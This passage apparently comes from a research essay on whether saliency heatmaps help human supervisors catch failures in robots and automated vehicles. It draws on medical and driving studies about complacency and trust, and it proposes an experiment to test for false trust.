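Doctors can also check a heatmap against medical knowledge. Kayser and colleagues could ask radiologists to rate the explanations because experts broadly agree on what pneumonia looks like and where it appears. Nobody has an equivalent standard for where a robot should look. It might need the cup, its gripper, the edge of the table or something it saw three seconds ago, so a good policy could produce an unusual map. Supervisors would therefore find it harder to treat a strange map as a warning, which is how heatmaps seem to have helped doctors most.

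Doctors in the medical studies also had to enter a judgement for every image, whereas an agent acts unless someone stops it, so a supervisor can accept its decision by doing nothing. The two mammogram studies were set up so that about 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, but a driving system good enough for public roads would make serious mistakes far less often. Its supervisor might see thousands of sensible maps before one accompanies a dangerous decision, and by then might have stopped looking closely.

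*Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to this situation. Participants acted as remote assistants for automated vehicles. They watched video from a vehicle, with boxes, a saliency map or both marking the objects the system had detected. The type of display made no difference to how well they understood the system or how predictable they found it. The experiment also measured complacency, but the abstract describes those results only as a starting point for further research. A map of what a vehicle has detected also doesn't explain why it braked or steered.

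*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, a paper on displays for automated cars, separates detecting the objects around the car from predicting what they will do and planning the car's own movement. In the example of the crossing, the car could detect the pedestrian but wrongly predict that they will wait on the pavement. A heatmap that was bright over the pedestrian would not reveal this mistake, but a display of the pedestrian's predicted path or the car's planned speed would. The paper also warns that people who trust a car too much tend not to monitor it enough.

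People who get more information about a situation may wait longer to intervene. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) tested drivers who had another task to do while an automated car drove. When a stopped car appeared ahead, drivers who received more information about the situation took control after 9.9 seconds on average, compared with 8.0 seconds for those who received less. The better-informed drivers also got closer to the stopped car before changing lanes. The information did not include heatmaps, and waiting longer isn't necessarily a mistake, because a well-informed driver may know that there is still time. To tell justified confidence from false trust, the study would have needed situations in which the information was reassuring but the car was about to fail.

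Researchers could test heatmaps the same way, by showing supervisors videos of a robot that usually succeeds but sometimes fails. Half of the supervisors would also see a saliency map, and everyone would have a button to stop the robot. Some failures should come with sensible-looking maps and others with strange ones. If supervisors with maps missed more failures when the maps looked sensible, the maps would be creating false trust. The researchers would also have to count needless stops, because a supervisor could miss very few failures just by stopping the robot every few seconds.
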